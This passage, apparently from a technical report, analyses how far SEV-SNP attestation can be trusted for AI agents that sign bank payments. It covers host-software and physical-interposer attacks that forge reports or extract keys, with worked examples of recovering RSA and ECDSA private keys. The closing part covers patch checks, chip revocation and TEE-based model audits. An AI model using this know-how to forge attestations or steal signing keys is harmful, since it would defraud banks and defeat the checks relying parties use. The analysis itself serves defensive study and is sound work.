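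If the key exists only in approved guests, Lima can't sign with it. Microsoft's claim that the hash prevents relay attacks depends on this assumption, which is enough to protect payment requests that the agent signs one by one but may not be enough to protect the connection. A TLS server signs the key shares, so a signature made for one connection fails on another. But an AgentMesh agent signs a challenge, and if Oslo answers challenges from any peer, Lima can forward the signed response along with the evidence.

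The bank would then complete the handshake over a connection that ends at Lima. Lima couldn't forge a signed payment request, but it could read any account data the bank sent back. If the bank accepted unsigned requests after the handshake, Lima could send its own. Ordinary TLS authentication of the agent's server would block this unless the attacker had also stolen that server's credentials.

Microsoft could close the gap by including in the hash's input a value that both agents derive from the secret of their TLS connection. The hash would still be 32 bytes long, so it would still fit in REPORT_DATA.

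## Attacks by the host's own software, 2025 to 2026

In the relay attacks on WhatsApp's design, every attestation report was genuine and the attacker diverted the connection. Researchers have also attacked SEV-SNP itself, using only software that a server's operator controls. Some of these attacks make a genuine Secure Processor sign a false report. Others leave the report true but let the host read the guest's secrets or change what the guest does. AMD's threat model treats the hypervisor and the BIOS as hostile, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand all of these attacks.

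### Fabricked and the table that stayed empty

Infinity Fabric is the network inside an AMD server chip. It connects the processor cores, the memory controllers, the Secure Processor and the bridges to outside devices, and its routing rules determine whether a request for a given address goes to memory or to a device. The BIOS sets some of these rules at startup, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are attached. AMD doesn't trust the BIOS, so the Secure Processor checks the configuration before turning on SEV-SNP.

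Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich showed in *FABRICKED* that this check was incomplete. A malicious BIOS couldn't change the rules for memory, but it could change those for devices. The fabric applied the device rules first, which the researchers had not expected from AMD's documentation, so the Secure Processor could write to what it treated as memory while the data went elsewhere. The researchers diverted its writes while it was setting up the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which is supposed to keep the host from altering guests' memory. The table never received its protective entries, and SEV-SNP started anyway.

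The Secure Processor keeps each guest's launch measurement and policy in a page of ordinary memory that the RMP protects. Once that protection is gone, a host can defeat a keystore in two ways. It can launch an image that leaks keys and replace its measurement with that of the approved image. The attestation report then has a valid signature, the right measurement and a fresh nonce, so the keystore releases the purchasing agent's key. The host can also launch the approved image, turn on debugging afterwards, and have the Secure Processor decrypt the guest's memory.

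The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS but no physical access. The BIOS on the researchers' test server was unsigned, and SEV-SNP still started after they replaced part of it. Uko reports a success rate of 100 percent.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the security bulletin on Fabricked, says in its summary that the flaw affects "some Zen 5-based products". Zen 5 is the core design in the EPYC 9005 series, but the bulletin's table also lists fixes for the 7003, 8004 and 9004 series, which use Zen 3 and Zen 4. A verifier who read only the summary could leave the minimum firmware version for those older chips too low.

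RMPocalypse attacked the same stage of startup before Fabricked did. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October 2025 that it exploited a race condition while the Secure Processor was initializing the same table. The researchers could extract all of a guest's secrets with a 100 percent success rate.

### BreakFAST needs only the hypervisor

An intruder who takes over a hypervisor doesn't necessarily control the BIOS too. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, removes the need to control the BIOS by using a confused-deputy attack, in which an attacker tricks a more privileged component into misusing its privileges.

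The hypervisor may not change the chip's most sensitive settings, but the Secure Processor may. The Secure Processor also does routine jobs for the hypervisor, such as moving a guest's pages. Giersfeld and colleagues found that the hypervisor could make the addresses of some on-chip components overlap with ordinary memory. When the Secure Processor then did a routine job on that memory, it wrote to a component instead, with the highest privilege on the chip. The researchers used this to turn off the check that keeps attached devices out of guests' memory.

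The BreakFAST researchers forged attestation reports and turned on debugging in production guests, on an EPYC 9334 (Zen 4) and an EPYC 9135 (Zen 5). Every attempt succeeded, in 1 to 25 milliseconds, without any prior knowledge of the guest. According to their website (XCA, *BreakFAST*, 2026), they reported the flaw to AMD on September 26, 2025, and agreed to keep it secret until May 12, 2026.

AMD's current bulletin (2026) divides BreakFAST into two vulnerabilities. The more serious one could let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor, which derives the keys that sign attestation reports. Requiring a minimum TCB version would limit the damage, because an attacker who controls old firmware should not be able to compute the key for a newer version.

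### Mior and the graphics card

Mior, made public in November 2026, also interferes with RMP setup. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that an ETH Zurich team, including some of the researchers behind Fabricked, diverted the Secure Processor's writes into the memory of a graphics card the team controlled. The team believes the Secure Processor reads the values back to check them. The card could return those values, so startup finished without an error while part of the real RMP stayed uninitialized, including the entry that protects the RMP itself.

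The researchers then turned on debugging in a guest that prohibited it, and read and wrote the guest's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they copied a harmless guest's measurement into a malicious guest, whose attestation reports then carried the harmless guest's measurement. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding on, so requiring that feature does not protect a verifier against Mior.

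The attacker must control the hypervisor, the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card, but XCA's *Mior* (2026) classes the attack as software-only. A server that runs an agent's model locally may well already have a suitable card. The team tested one EPYC 9135 and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected, but had no setup for changing the BIOS on machines with those chips.

Mior exploits a different flaw from Fabricked and worked on firmware from before and after the Fabricked fix. AMD lists SEV firmware dated August 12, 2026, as a fix for Mior, and planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware in December. Until then, operators who wait for their server maker's BIOS update do not have the complete fix.

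### A copied seed on Milan chips

The forgeries so far need a vulnerable server each time, because the server's Secure Processor produces the signature. An attacker who extracts the secret seed behind a chip's signing keys gains more lasting power. According to Asad and colleagues, researchers have extracted such a seed on the EPYC 7003 series, codenamed Milan.

Anyone who has a chip's seed can sign a report on any computer, without running a guest. The report can contain any measurement, policy or REPORT_DATA, and its certificate chain still ends at AMD's root key. One chip's seed is enough, because most verifiers accept any genuine AMD processor.

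A firmware update can't protect a secret that an attacker has already copied. Whether requiring a minimum TCB version helps depends on the stage at which the attacker obtained the secret. If the keys for all versions derive from it, the attacker can claim a recent version. A verifier would then have to reject the affected chip through revocation, accept only chips whose history it knows, or stop accepting Milan chips. The last option is the simplest for a bank, but it excludes every honest operator with Milan servers.

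### True reports from guests that the host can read

Staleus, another ETH Zurich attack, also misleads the Secure Processor, but without needing a false report. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) claim they can read and write "within a fully attested CVM" (confidential virtual machine). They attacked the coordination between the Secure Processor and the main cores' caches, which hold recently changed data before it reaches memory. A malicious hypervisor can turn this coordination off, and the Secure Processor may then use outdated data when it copies a guest's pages.

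AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* covers a flaw that fits this description in fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors (Zen 4 and Zen 5). AMD rates the attack as difficult because it depends on a race condition and precise timing. It describes the danger as lost updates and corrupted data, whereas Schlüter and Shinde claim more broadly that an attacker can read and write. If they are right, a host could take a signing key from a guest that had passed every check.

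#### StackWarp and one faulty signature

A running program keeps return addresses and temporary data in an area of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the current position in it. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found in *StackWarp* that a hypervisor could shift this pointer inside an SEV-SNP guest. The program then continues in the wrong place or uses the wrong data, even though the host never accesses the guest's encrypted memory.

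AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes the flaw to inadequate access controls on an internal processor setting. The attacker must control the hypervisor and use the second thread of the core running the guest, which requires simultaneous multithreading (SMT). CISPA, the German research institute where most of the team works, lists Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected, but AMD lists the EPYC 7001 and 7002 series, which predate SEV-SNP, as not affected.

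According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature, got past password checks, and ran code in the guest's kernel. One faulty signature can be enough to recover the key because of a long-known weakness in a common way of computing RSA signatures.

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q, and anyone who finds p or q can compute the private key. To save time, many programs compute a signature in two halves, one modulo p and one modulo q, and then combine them. If a fault corrupts only one half, the combined signature is wrong modulo one prime but correct modulo the other, and an attacker can use that difference to find a prime.

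In a small example, p = 11 and q = 13, so N = 143, the public exponent is 7 and the message is 5. The correct signature is 125, because 125⁷ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 143. If a fault changes the half modulo 13 from 8 to 9, the combined signature becomes 48, and 48⁷ leaves a remainder of 126. Subtracting the message gives 126 − 5 = 121, and the largest number that divides both 121 and 143 is 11, which is p. This calculation is still fast for real key sizes, and it uses only the public key, the message and the faulty signature.

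A signing program can protect itself by verifying each signature with the public key before releasing it. AgentMesh's agents use Ed25519 keys, which don't depend on secret primes, so this calculation doesn't apply to them. But a host that can run code in the guest's kernel can still read an Ed25519 key from the agent's memory.

#### Heracles, Skyfall and power measurements

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) observed in *Heracles* that the hypervisor can have a guest's encrypted pages moved in memory, and that the same data encrypts differently at each address. If the hypervisor can also influence some of the guest's data, it can learn how chosen data encrypts at a particular address and compare that with the ciphertext of a secret. The researchers used this to recover kernel memory, cryptographic keys and passwords. The attack threatens any agent signing key that stays in memory between signatures.

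The attack requires the host to both read the ciphertext and relocate the pages, so preventing either should stop it. Ciphertext hiding prevents the host from reading the ciphertext, and the newer policy bit PAGE_SWAP_DISABLE prevents it from relocating the pages.

Skyfall takes data from the processor's cache. *SKYFALL*, the researchers' own summary, explains that AMD's processors use short hashes of addresses to predict where in the cache data is. Two addresses can have the same hash, so a program with high privileges can sometimes obtain data from another address. The attack builds on a group of flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025 and exploits gaps in their fixes.

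The Hacker News reports that the Skyfall team, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a guest's saved registers and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, the researchers modified the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker would need only the hypervisor, which could advance the guest in small steps until the key appeared there.

A signing key normally passes through the registers each time the agent signs, so an agent that signs often would give the host many chances to capture it. Keeping the key encrypted at all other times would not prevent this. AMD released microcode against Skyfall on August 12, 2026, and planned to send server makers the platform firmware in November.

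PowerHooK obtains bytes of an encryption key from power measurements taken through the processor's own interface. AMD replied that this is another way of exploiting known vulnerabilities, and that SEV-SNP supports a configuration that addresses access to the interface. A host could use this attack while the guest runs exactly the software identified in its attestation report.

### Which fixes a verifier can see

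A fix protects a relying party only if it is installed on the server, and the operator may not want it installed. The following table lists whether an attestation report can show that a fix is installed, as of mid-November 2026. The table gives version numbers in decimal, though AMD writes them in hexadecimal.

| Attack | First fix for EPYC servers | Made public | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
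| Fabricked | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | April 14, 2026 | TCB version: SNP firmware 29 on the 7003 series, 28 on the 8004 and 9004, 5 on the 9005. On the 7003, also bit 4 of the mitigation vectors |
| BreakFAST | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | May 12, 2026 | No published value since September 24, 2026 |
| Staleus | Package GenoaPI 1.0.0.H on the 8004 series | 2026 | Fabricked's minimum may indicate the same package |
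| Mior | August 12, 2026 | November 2026 | Probably the SNP firmware number in the TCB version |
| Milan seed extraction | Firmware cannot retract a copied seed | Before 2026 | Only the chip's identity or revocation status |
| StackWarp | June 30 to July 14, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | TCB version: a microcode minimum for each chip variant, but none for the 8004 series. PLATFORM_INFO shows whether SMT is on |
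| Heracles | Restrictions in the guest's policy or on the platform | 2025 | Ciphertext hiding in PLATFORM_INFO, or PAGE_SWAP_DISABLE in POLICY |
| Skyfall | August 12, 2026 | November 2026 | Probably the microcode number in the TCB version |

Thomas-Krenn, a server vendor, lists the Staleus package in *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). AMD had released that package to server makers by December 15, 2025, as part of the response to Fabricked.

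The BreakFAST fix is hard for a verifier to check for because AMD removed the TCB values and mitigation bits from the bulletin in September, without giving a reason. The BreakFAST and Fabricked fixes came in the same firmware packages, so a verifier could require Fabricked's minimum instead. However, a hypervisor can replace the SNP firmware separately, and its version number may not show whether the rest of the package is installed. That could be why AMD withdrew the values.

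The minimum microcode versions needed to fix StackWarp came out on February 27, 2026, six weeks after the flaw became public. They differ even within the 7003 series, where an ordinary Milan chip needs microcode 222 and a Milan-X needs 71. A verifier that requires 222 for the whole series rejects a patched Milan-X, and one that requires 71 accepts an unpatched Milan. A verifier that can't tell the two apart can require the guest to run with SMT off, though this reduces performance somewhat.

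AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) shows why checking the TCB version alone can be insufficient. The bulletin concerns an attack that requires physical access, and the fix is visible only through bit 5 of PLATFORM_INFO. On Milan, AMD did not raise the bootloader's version number in the fixed package, so a verifier that checked only version numbers could not distinguish a fixed server from a vulnerable one.

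Cloud customers depend on the provider to install the updates. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54510* (2026) cites a Google Cloud notice on Fabricked, GCP-2026-019. A notice like this covers the provider's fleet in general, while customers can use the attestation report to check the particular server they are using. If AMD hasn't published a value to check, they can only rely on what the provider tells them.

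### Fabricked between August 2025 and April 2026

Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and AMD published its bulletin on April 14, 2026. Between those dates, a verifier that followed all the public advice could still have accepted a forged attestation report.

Suppose that the purchasing agent runs on an EPYC 9005 server and that the bank checks its attestation reports itself. Suppose also that version 4 of the SNP firmware was current in autumn 2025, and that the bank required it. The bank's decisions would then have changed as follows:

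| Date | What the bank could know | Minimum version | Report with version 4 | Report with version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2025 | Nothing about the flaw | 4 | Accept | Not available |
| January 10, 2026 | A newer version exists | 4 | Accept | Accept |
| April 20, 2026 | Fabricked, with AMD's minimum | 5 | Reject | Accept |
| May 20, 2026 | BreakFAST as well | 5 | Reject | Accept |
| Mid-November 2026 | Mior as well | The version with the Mior fix | Reject | Reject |

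In October, no policy could have helped the bank, because even the newest firmware was vulnerable. On November 26, AMD released the fix for this series to server makers, who still had to include it in their own BIOS updates. AMD published the required version 139 days later. For the 8004 and 9004 series, the gap was 120 days.

In January, the bank could have protected itself, without knowing why it needed to, by raising its minimum firmware version whenever AMD released a new one. But it would also have rejected agents whose operators were still waiting for an update from their server maker. A bank with thousands of customers might reasonably allow operators a few months to update, and Fabricked would have remained usable during that time.

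By May, the bank had responded to both published attacks, but a host could still have used Mior, which worked on patched and unpatched firmware. AMD released its first fix for Mior on August 12. From the day Fabricked was reported until then, apparently no released firmware for the EPYC 9005 series resisted both Fabricked and Mior. Few people probably knew about either flaw for most of that time, but the bank couldn't confirm that from any attestation report.

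### Reports already on file

Many relying parties store attestation reports to prove later what software an agent was running. Suppose the bank filed a report on October 1, 2025, together with a large payment. When the bank checks the report again after April 14, 2026, the signature, certificate chain and measurement are still correct, but the bank has since learned that a malicious guest could have produced the same file.

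The bank can use the TCB version to filter its archive for reports that Fabricked could have forged. In a Fabricked attack, the Secure Processor runs genuine firmware and signs with the key for its real version, so a forged report still shows version 4. Setting aside every report below version 5 therefore removes all the Fabricked forgeries. It also removes all the accurate reports from unpatched servers, because the bank can't tell them from the forgeries.

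After Mior, the bank has to sort the archive again, because reports with version 5 that passed the first sort are now in doubt too. For BreakFAST, AMD no longer publishes a value to sort by. StackWarp and Skyfall leave the measurement in an old report correct, but the bank can no longer infer that only the measured software could use the signing key.

The value of a doubtful attestation report depends on who controlled the server. If a large cloud provider ran it and the agent's operator was an ordinary tenant, only the provider or an intruder in its systems could have forged the report, so it is still fairly good evidence about the tenant. If the operator owned the server, the operator had the access needed to forge the report and a possible motive, so the report is little better as evidence than the operator's own statement.

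The report has no date field, so after a flaw is disclosed, anyone with an unpatched server can try to forge a report and present it as an old one. The bank should record when it received each report and which nonce it had sent, and protect this record from later changes. It should also keep each full report and its certificates, not just a "verified" result, so that when the next flaw appears it can identify which archived reports are affected.

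A new attestation report can show that an approved image is running on patched firmware today, but it doesn't make the old report trustworthy, because the operator could have installed both the image and the firmware yesterday.

### AMD's ratings and the case for patching

AMD rates most of these flaws as moderate on the CVSS scale, which runs from 0 to 10. The score is 5.9 for Fabricated, and 5.9 and 8.5 for the two BreakFAST vulnerabilities. AMD gives StackWarp 3.2 under version 3.1 of the scale and 4.6 under version 4.0.

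These scores are a poor guide for a relying party. CVSS lowers a score when an attack requires administrator privileges, because an administrator can already do great harm on an ordinary server. But SEV-SNP is meant to protect guests from the administrator. AMD's rating for StackWarp also counts no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers recovered a private key. The Fabricked researchers showed a loss of both integrity and confidentiality, but AMD's rating counts only integrity, and an older-style rating that Tenable also lists counts only confidentiality.

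Patches and minimum TCB versions arguably restore trust. AMD has released at least a first fix for each attack on the Secure Processor's setup. The signing key depends on the firmware version, so a host that stays on vulnerable firmware can't easily pretend to have updated it. Once AMD publishes a minimum version, any verifier can enforce it without the host's cooperation. All the demonstrations took place in laboratories, and SecurityWeek considers the chances of a real StackWarp attack small. It names rogue employees of a cloud provider and sophisticated intruders as the likely attackers.

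This argument is strongest for a cloud tenant who distrusts the provider only as a precaution. It also assumes that the guest stays on the server that produced the report, so the verifier must guard against migration. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (Paradžik et al.) suggests small design changes that would let outsiders detect when a guest moves to a vulnerable platform.

Giersfeld and colleagues doubt that fixing individual flaws is enough. They consider BreakFAST the second example of a class, interconnect corruption attacks, and trace it to several weaknesses in how AMD's chips route requests and assign privileges. They offer narrow fixes as a stopgap and recommend deeper changes to the architecture. On their website, XCA, they attribute the class to a gap between security requirements and interconnects designed for performance. Mior supports their view, since it reached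 the same table through the same network after AMD had fixed Fabricked.

Patching also doesn't protect secrets that have already leaked. If a host used Fabricked in October 2025 to copy the purchasing agent's signing key, the bank's higher minimum in April would not stop the thief from signing payment requests with it. The operator has to replace the key after installing the fix. Signing the new key with the old one, as AgentMesh does by default, isn't enough, because the thief can do that too. A fresh guest on patched firmware should generate the new key, and the registry should accept it only with a new attestation report.

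## Attacks by whoever holds the machine

The host software in the previous section could reach a guest's memory only through the processor. Someone with physical access to the server can also tamper with the memory modules, which plug into the motherboard outside the protected chip. Researchers have published several such attacks on server processors since December 2024, including three that affect AMD's. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work put the cost of equipment for intercepting memory traffic at around $170,000. The equipment for the three attacks that affect AMD processors costs far less. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory.

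| | BadRAM | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | December 2024 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Access needed | The memory module once, or in some cases only software | Motherboard and administrator rights | Motherboard and the host's kernel |
| Equipment | About $10 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory | DDR4 and DDR5 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| AMD processors | EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 | EPYC 7003 | Zen 5 EPYC |
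| Result on AMD | Forged attestation reports | Corruption or replay of guest memory | Signing keys from inside a guest |
| Result on Intel | Blocked on TDX and current SGX | Read and write access to SGX memory | A key that certifies report signatures |

### A memory module that misreports its size

Each memory module has a small chip that stores the module's size, which the BIOS reads at startup. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) changed the stored size so that a module appeared larger than it was. The processor then used the extra addresses, which led to memory cells that already had another address.

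If a 16-gigabyte memory module reports its size as 32 gigabytes, a purchasing agent's budget stored at the 3-gigabyte address can also be reached at the 19-gigabyte address. The Reverse Map Table has a separate entry for each address. The first entry assigns the page to the guest, so the processor blocks the host's writes there. The second assigns it to the hypervisor, so the host can use that address to replay an old copy of the budget.

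The table and the Secure Processor's records of launch measurements are also stored in ordinary memory, so an alias can expose them. According to Wilke (2025), brief physical access is enough to create aliases and forge SEV-SNP reports.

BadRAM doesn't always require physical access to the server. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists two other routes: administrator access on a server whose memory module lets software rewrite the module's size information, and control over the mechanism that authorizes BIOS updates. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile administrator, which is probably why AMD fixed BadRAM even though it excludes physical attacks from SEV-SNP's threat model.

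*Rogue Memory*, the researchers' summary, explains that Intel's TDX and current SGX already checked for aliases at startup. AMD added a similar check. Bit 5 of PLATFORM_INFO in the attestation report is 1 if the check has finished since the last reset and found no aliases. The fix needs SNP firmware 23 on the EPYC 7003 series and 22 on the 8004 and 9004, as well as newer platform firmware. The minimum for Fabricked is already higher than those numbers, but a verifier that enforces it should still check the bit, because the firmware number doesn't show whether the check ran. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed AMD's fix.

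### Aliases that appear after startup

Battering RAM gets past this check with an interposer, a small circuit board between the memory module and its slot. The interposer passes everything through unchanged while the server starts. The attacker later switches it to redirect protected addresses to places the attacker controls, which, according to The Hacker News (2025), allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory". *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) confirms that the attack evades alias detection at startup. A report from a server under attack could therefore still show a completed alias check.

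The interposer works only with DDR4, and the EPYC 7003 series is the only SEV-SNP processor line that uses it. Jo Van Bulck, one of the researchers, said in a statement from KU Leuven that "limited physical access to a server's motherboard" is enough.

### What TEE.fail extracted from AMD and from Intel

TEE.fail uses an interposer to record the encrypted data that passes between the processor and a DDR5 module, without changing anything in memory. Because the encryption is deterministic, the attacker can recognize when the same value returns to the same address. The attacker also needs control of the host's kernel to direct the secret data to the observed module and to pause the protected program at the right moments. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes it as a three-minute attack.

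On an AMD Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. The keys were for ECDSA, a signature method that needs a new secret number k for every signature. OpenSSL processes k a few bits at a time, fetching a table entry for each group of bits. The researchers built a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts and matched each fetched entry against it to learn k group by group. OpenSSL's code was "constant-time", meaning its timing doesn't depend on the secret. AMD recommends such code against side channels, but it didn't prevent this attack.

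One value of k is enough to compute the private key d:

d = (s × k − h) ÷ r, modulo n

Here h is the message's digest, r and s are the two parts of the signature, and n is a public constant. As a toy example, let n = 23, h = 4, r = 3 and s = 8, and suppose the attacker has learned that k = 6. Then 8 × 6 − 4 = 44, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23, so the private key is 21 ÷ 3 = 7. Each of AgentMesh's Ed25519 signatures also depends on a secret number, and anyone who learns it can compute the private key. A similar attack on them is therefore plausible, though the researchers demonstrated theirs on ECDSA.

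Ciphertext hiding made no difference. It stops the hypervisor from reading ciphertext through the processor, but the interposer reads it from the memory connection.

On Intel, the researchers obtained something more powerful, a Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. They extracted it from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date. They could then sign reports about any software, on any computer, without using a TEE.

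Chuang and colleagues do not claim to have extracted an AMD attestation key. *TEE Anchor* explains that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can observe them. AMD's Secure Processor itself derives and uses the VCEK, so watching the memory modules presumably doesn't reveal it. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that an attacker can extract attestation keys, but doesn't mention that the researchers did so only on Intel.

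The forged Intel reports defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation, because a verifier relies on the processor's report to learn which machine the GPU serves. The TEE.fail researchers passed the check with a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer while running AI workloads without protection. Omega ties the GPU attestation to the processor's report with a hash in REPORT_DATA, but an attacker who can forge the whole report can put any hash there. On AMD, this attack would require a forged SEV-SNP report, which TEE.fail doesn't provide.

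The AMD result is still enough to defeat a keystore. The server's owner can launch the approved guest, let it pass attestation and receive the purchasing agent's key, then compute the key by observing the guest as it signs. Any program on any computer can then use the key to sign as the purchasing agent, while the guest continues to produce genuine reports. If the bank demanded a fresh report covering each payment, the owner would also need the key the guest uses to request reports, but the guest keeps that key in its memory too.

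Sharing a key among machines makes an attack on one of them more damaging. Secret Network, a blockchain system based on SGX, gives every participating server the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one server's enclave and used it to obtain the master key. Twenty copies of the purchasing agent sharing one released key would likewise be only as secure as the least protected server.

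### The vendors' position and the researchers' reply

AMD's bulletin on Battering RAM, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), announces no fix because the attack is outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. Four weeks later, AMD took the same position on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the attack as an extension of WireTap, the same team's earlier attack on Intel servers with DDR4 memory. It lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as the affected platforms, and also treats such attacks as out of scope.

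Chuang and colleagues accept that the vendors stated this limit, but object that many products ignore it. They examined BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble Ethereum transaction blocks and handles millions of dollars a month. Its users rely on the hardware so that they don't have to trust the operators. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without being detected. Many blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever the machine is.

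Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks. A bank doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that the guarantees can fail when the person holding the machine is hostile.

Neither vendor can easily repair existing chips. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change how its processors encrypt memory. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers produced different ciphertext at every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. Server designs omit this feature so that they can cover up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* calls robust hardware fixes unrealistic as of 2026, although AMD lists unspecified physical mitigations for its EPYC 9006 generation.

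### Revocation and lists of approved chips

An attestation key extracted from one machine works against every verifier that accepts any genuine processor, as does the seed copied from Milan chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how researchers obtained that seed using only software. They first ran their own code on the Secure Processor, then exploited weak access controls on the component that reads the chip's permanent secrets.

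A thief who forges reports with a stolen key can't claim to be a different chip, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. If the vendor revokes that chip's certificate, verifiers that check for revocation will reject the forgeries. But somebody has to discover the theft first, and the forged reports look genuine. *TEE Anchor* adds that a vendor may take time to act after being told that a machine is compromised.

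If the bank accepts only chips it has listed, a thief can't use a key from a secondhand server to deceive the bank, even if nobody has discovered the theft. The list fails only if the key came from a listed chip or an attacker can tamper with a listed machine.

Reports signed with a provider's VLEK complicate both measures because they need not identify individual chips. Many of the provider's machines may also share one VLEK, so revoking a leaked key could affect all of them.

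### From a chip's identity to its location

A chip identifier stays the same when somebody moves the processor from a guarded data center to an office. To learn the location, a verifier needs someone who knows where the chip is. Several proposals differ in who that is:

| Proposal | Who vouches for the machine | Use with SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider enrolled with AMD | Yes |
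| TEE Anchor | Any organization that signs a list of its chips | Yes |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The platform's owner | No |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A provider that certifies its machines' TPMs | Not yet |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organizations with a shared register | Depends on the registered chips |

With TEE Anchor, an organization issues a certificate for each chip identifier, and the verifier compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation report. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. The organization can itself revoke a certificate when it sells a server or suspects tampering. The method fails if the provider hides chip identifiers, and it assumes that no attacker can access the organization's machines.

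*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents Data Center Execution Assurance, a defence against an operator who runs a guest on a private server and forwards TPM requests to an honest machine in a cloud. The verifier checks that the cloud TPM's measurements match those in the guest's attestation report, and they should differ if they come from different machines. The prototype uses Intel TDX on Google Cloud. SEV-SNP has no registers like TDX's for measuring what loads after launch, so the method can't yet use AMD reports.

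The security proof assumes that nobody can forge a hardware signature. An attacker who used TEE.fail to extract an Intel key could write matching measurements into a forged report, so the verifier would also have to check the chip's identity against a list.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, keeps a signed register of where chips are located, which its members control jointly. Members may visit a machine in person or fit it with a beacon that reveals tampering, and a majority must approve each entry. *TEE Anchor* criticizes this as costly, but it makes the checks independent of the machine's owner, which matters when the owner is the party under examination.

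### Rented and self-owned servers

If the purchasing agent's operator rents a guest from a large cloud provider, it can't reach the motherboard, so it can't use an interposer to extract the agent's key. The bank has to confirm that the guest runs on the provider's hardware, because the operator could run the same image on its own server and send an equally valid report. The bank can require that the report be signed with the provider's VLEK or come from a chip on the provider's list.

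The bank then trusts the provider not to attack its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues consider this economically rational, since a provider that was caught would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. The argument is weaker for a single employee who has been bribed and has a few minutes at the server, though TEE.fail would also require that person to control the host's kernel. The server's location does not protect against host software, so if the operator rents a whole physical server and installs its own hypervisor, the bank still has to consider the attacks in the previous section.

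A company that attests its own servers has physical access to the motherboard, control of the host's kernel and unlimited time. It can extract the agent's signing key with equipment that costs less than $1,000 and keep sending the bank true reports about an approved guest. An endorsement that the company signs for its own chips doesn't help, because it proves only that the company owns them. A state that hosts its own servers is in the same position.

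The company could instead place its servers in a facility where it has no unsupervised access, and have an independent party record the chip identifiers. That party should receive the servers directly from the manufacturer, because a seed extracted earlier would still work. *TEE Anchor* and Rezabek et al. both assume that nobody has compromised the machine before it arrives.

If the company keeps its servers on its own premises, attestation still gives the bank some protection against outside intruders who steal key files. But the bank should give the attestation report only about as much weight as a signed promise when the risk is the company itself, and limit the payments it accepts accordingly.

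## Audits, regulation and international agreements

Researchers have proposed attestation as evidence for regulators deciding whether a model may go on sale and for states deciding whether a rival has kept an agreement. Both often have to judge software that the owner won't let them see, and neither can reduce its risk as easily as a bank, which can limit the payments it accepts from an agent. So far, researchers have tried attestation mainly in audits of AI models.

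### An audit inside a TEE

A company with a proprietary model doesn't want to give an auditor the model's weights. The auditor doesn't want to give the company the test questions, because the company could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both send their secrets to a TEE, which runs the test and signs the result. Suppose that the developer of the purchasing agent's model has to show a regulator that the model passed a safety benchmark. The audit would work as follows:

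1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the dataset.
2. A new TEE starts from a public image and generates a key pair. It publishes an attestation that covers the image and the public key.
3. The auditor and the developer each check this attestation. The auditor then encrypts the test code and dataset for the TEE, and the developer encrypts the weights.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the test code nor the model can interfere with the software around it. The test produces a single overall score.
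5. The TEE obtains a second attestation, which ties the score to the digests of the model, the test code and the dataset. It publishes this in a public log.

The log entry would be of little use to the bank if the developer could then serve a different model. So when a customer uses the model, a TEE compares the digest of the loaded weights with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, prompt, answer and audit score. If an answer reveals something the audit missed, the customer can use the attestation to show the regulator that the audited model produced that answer.

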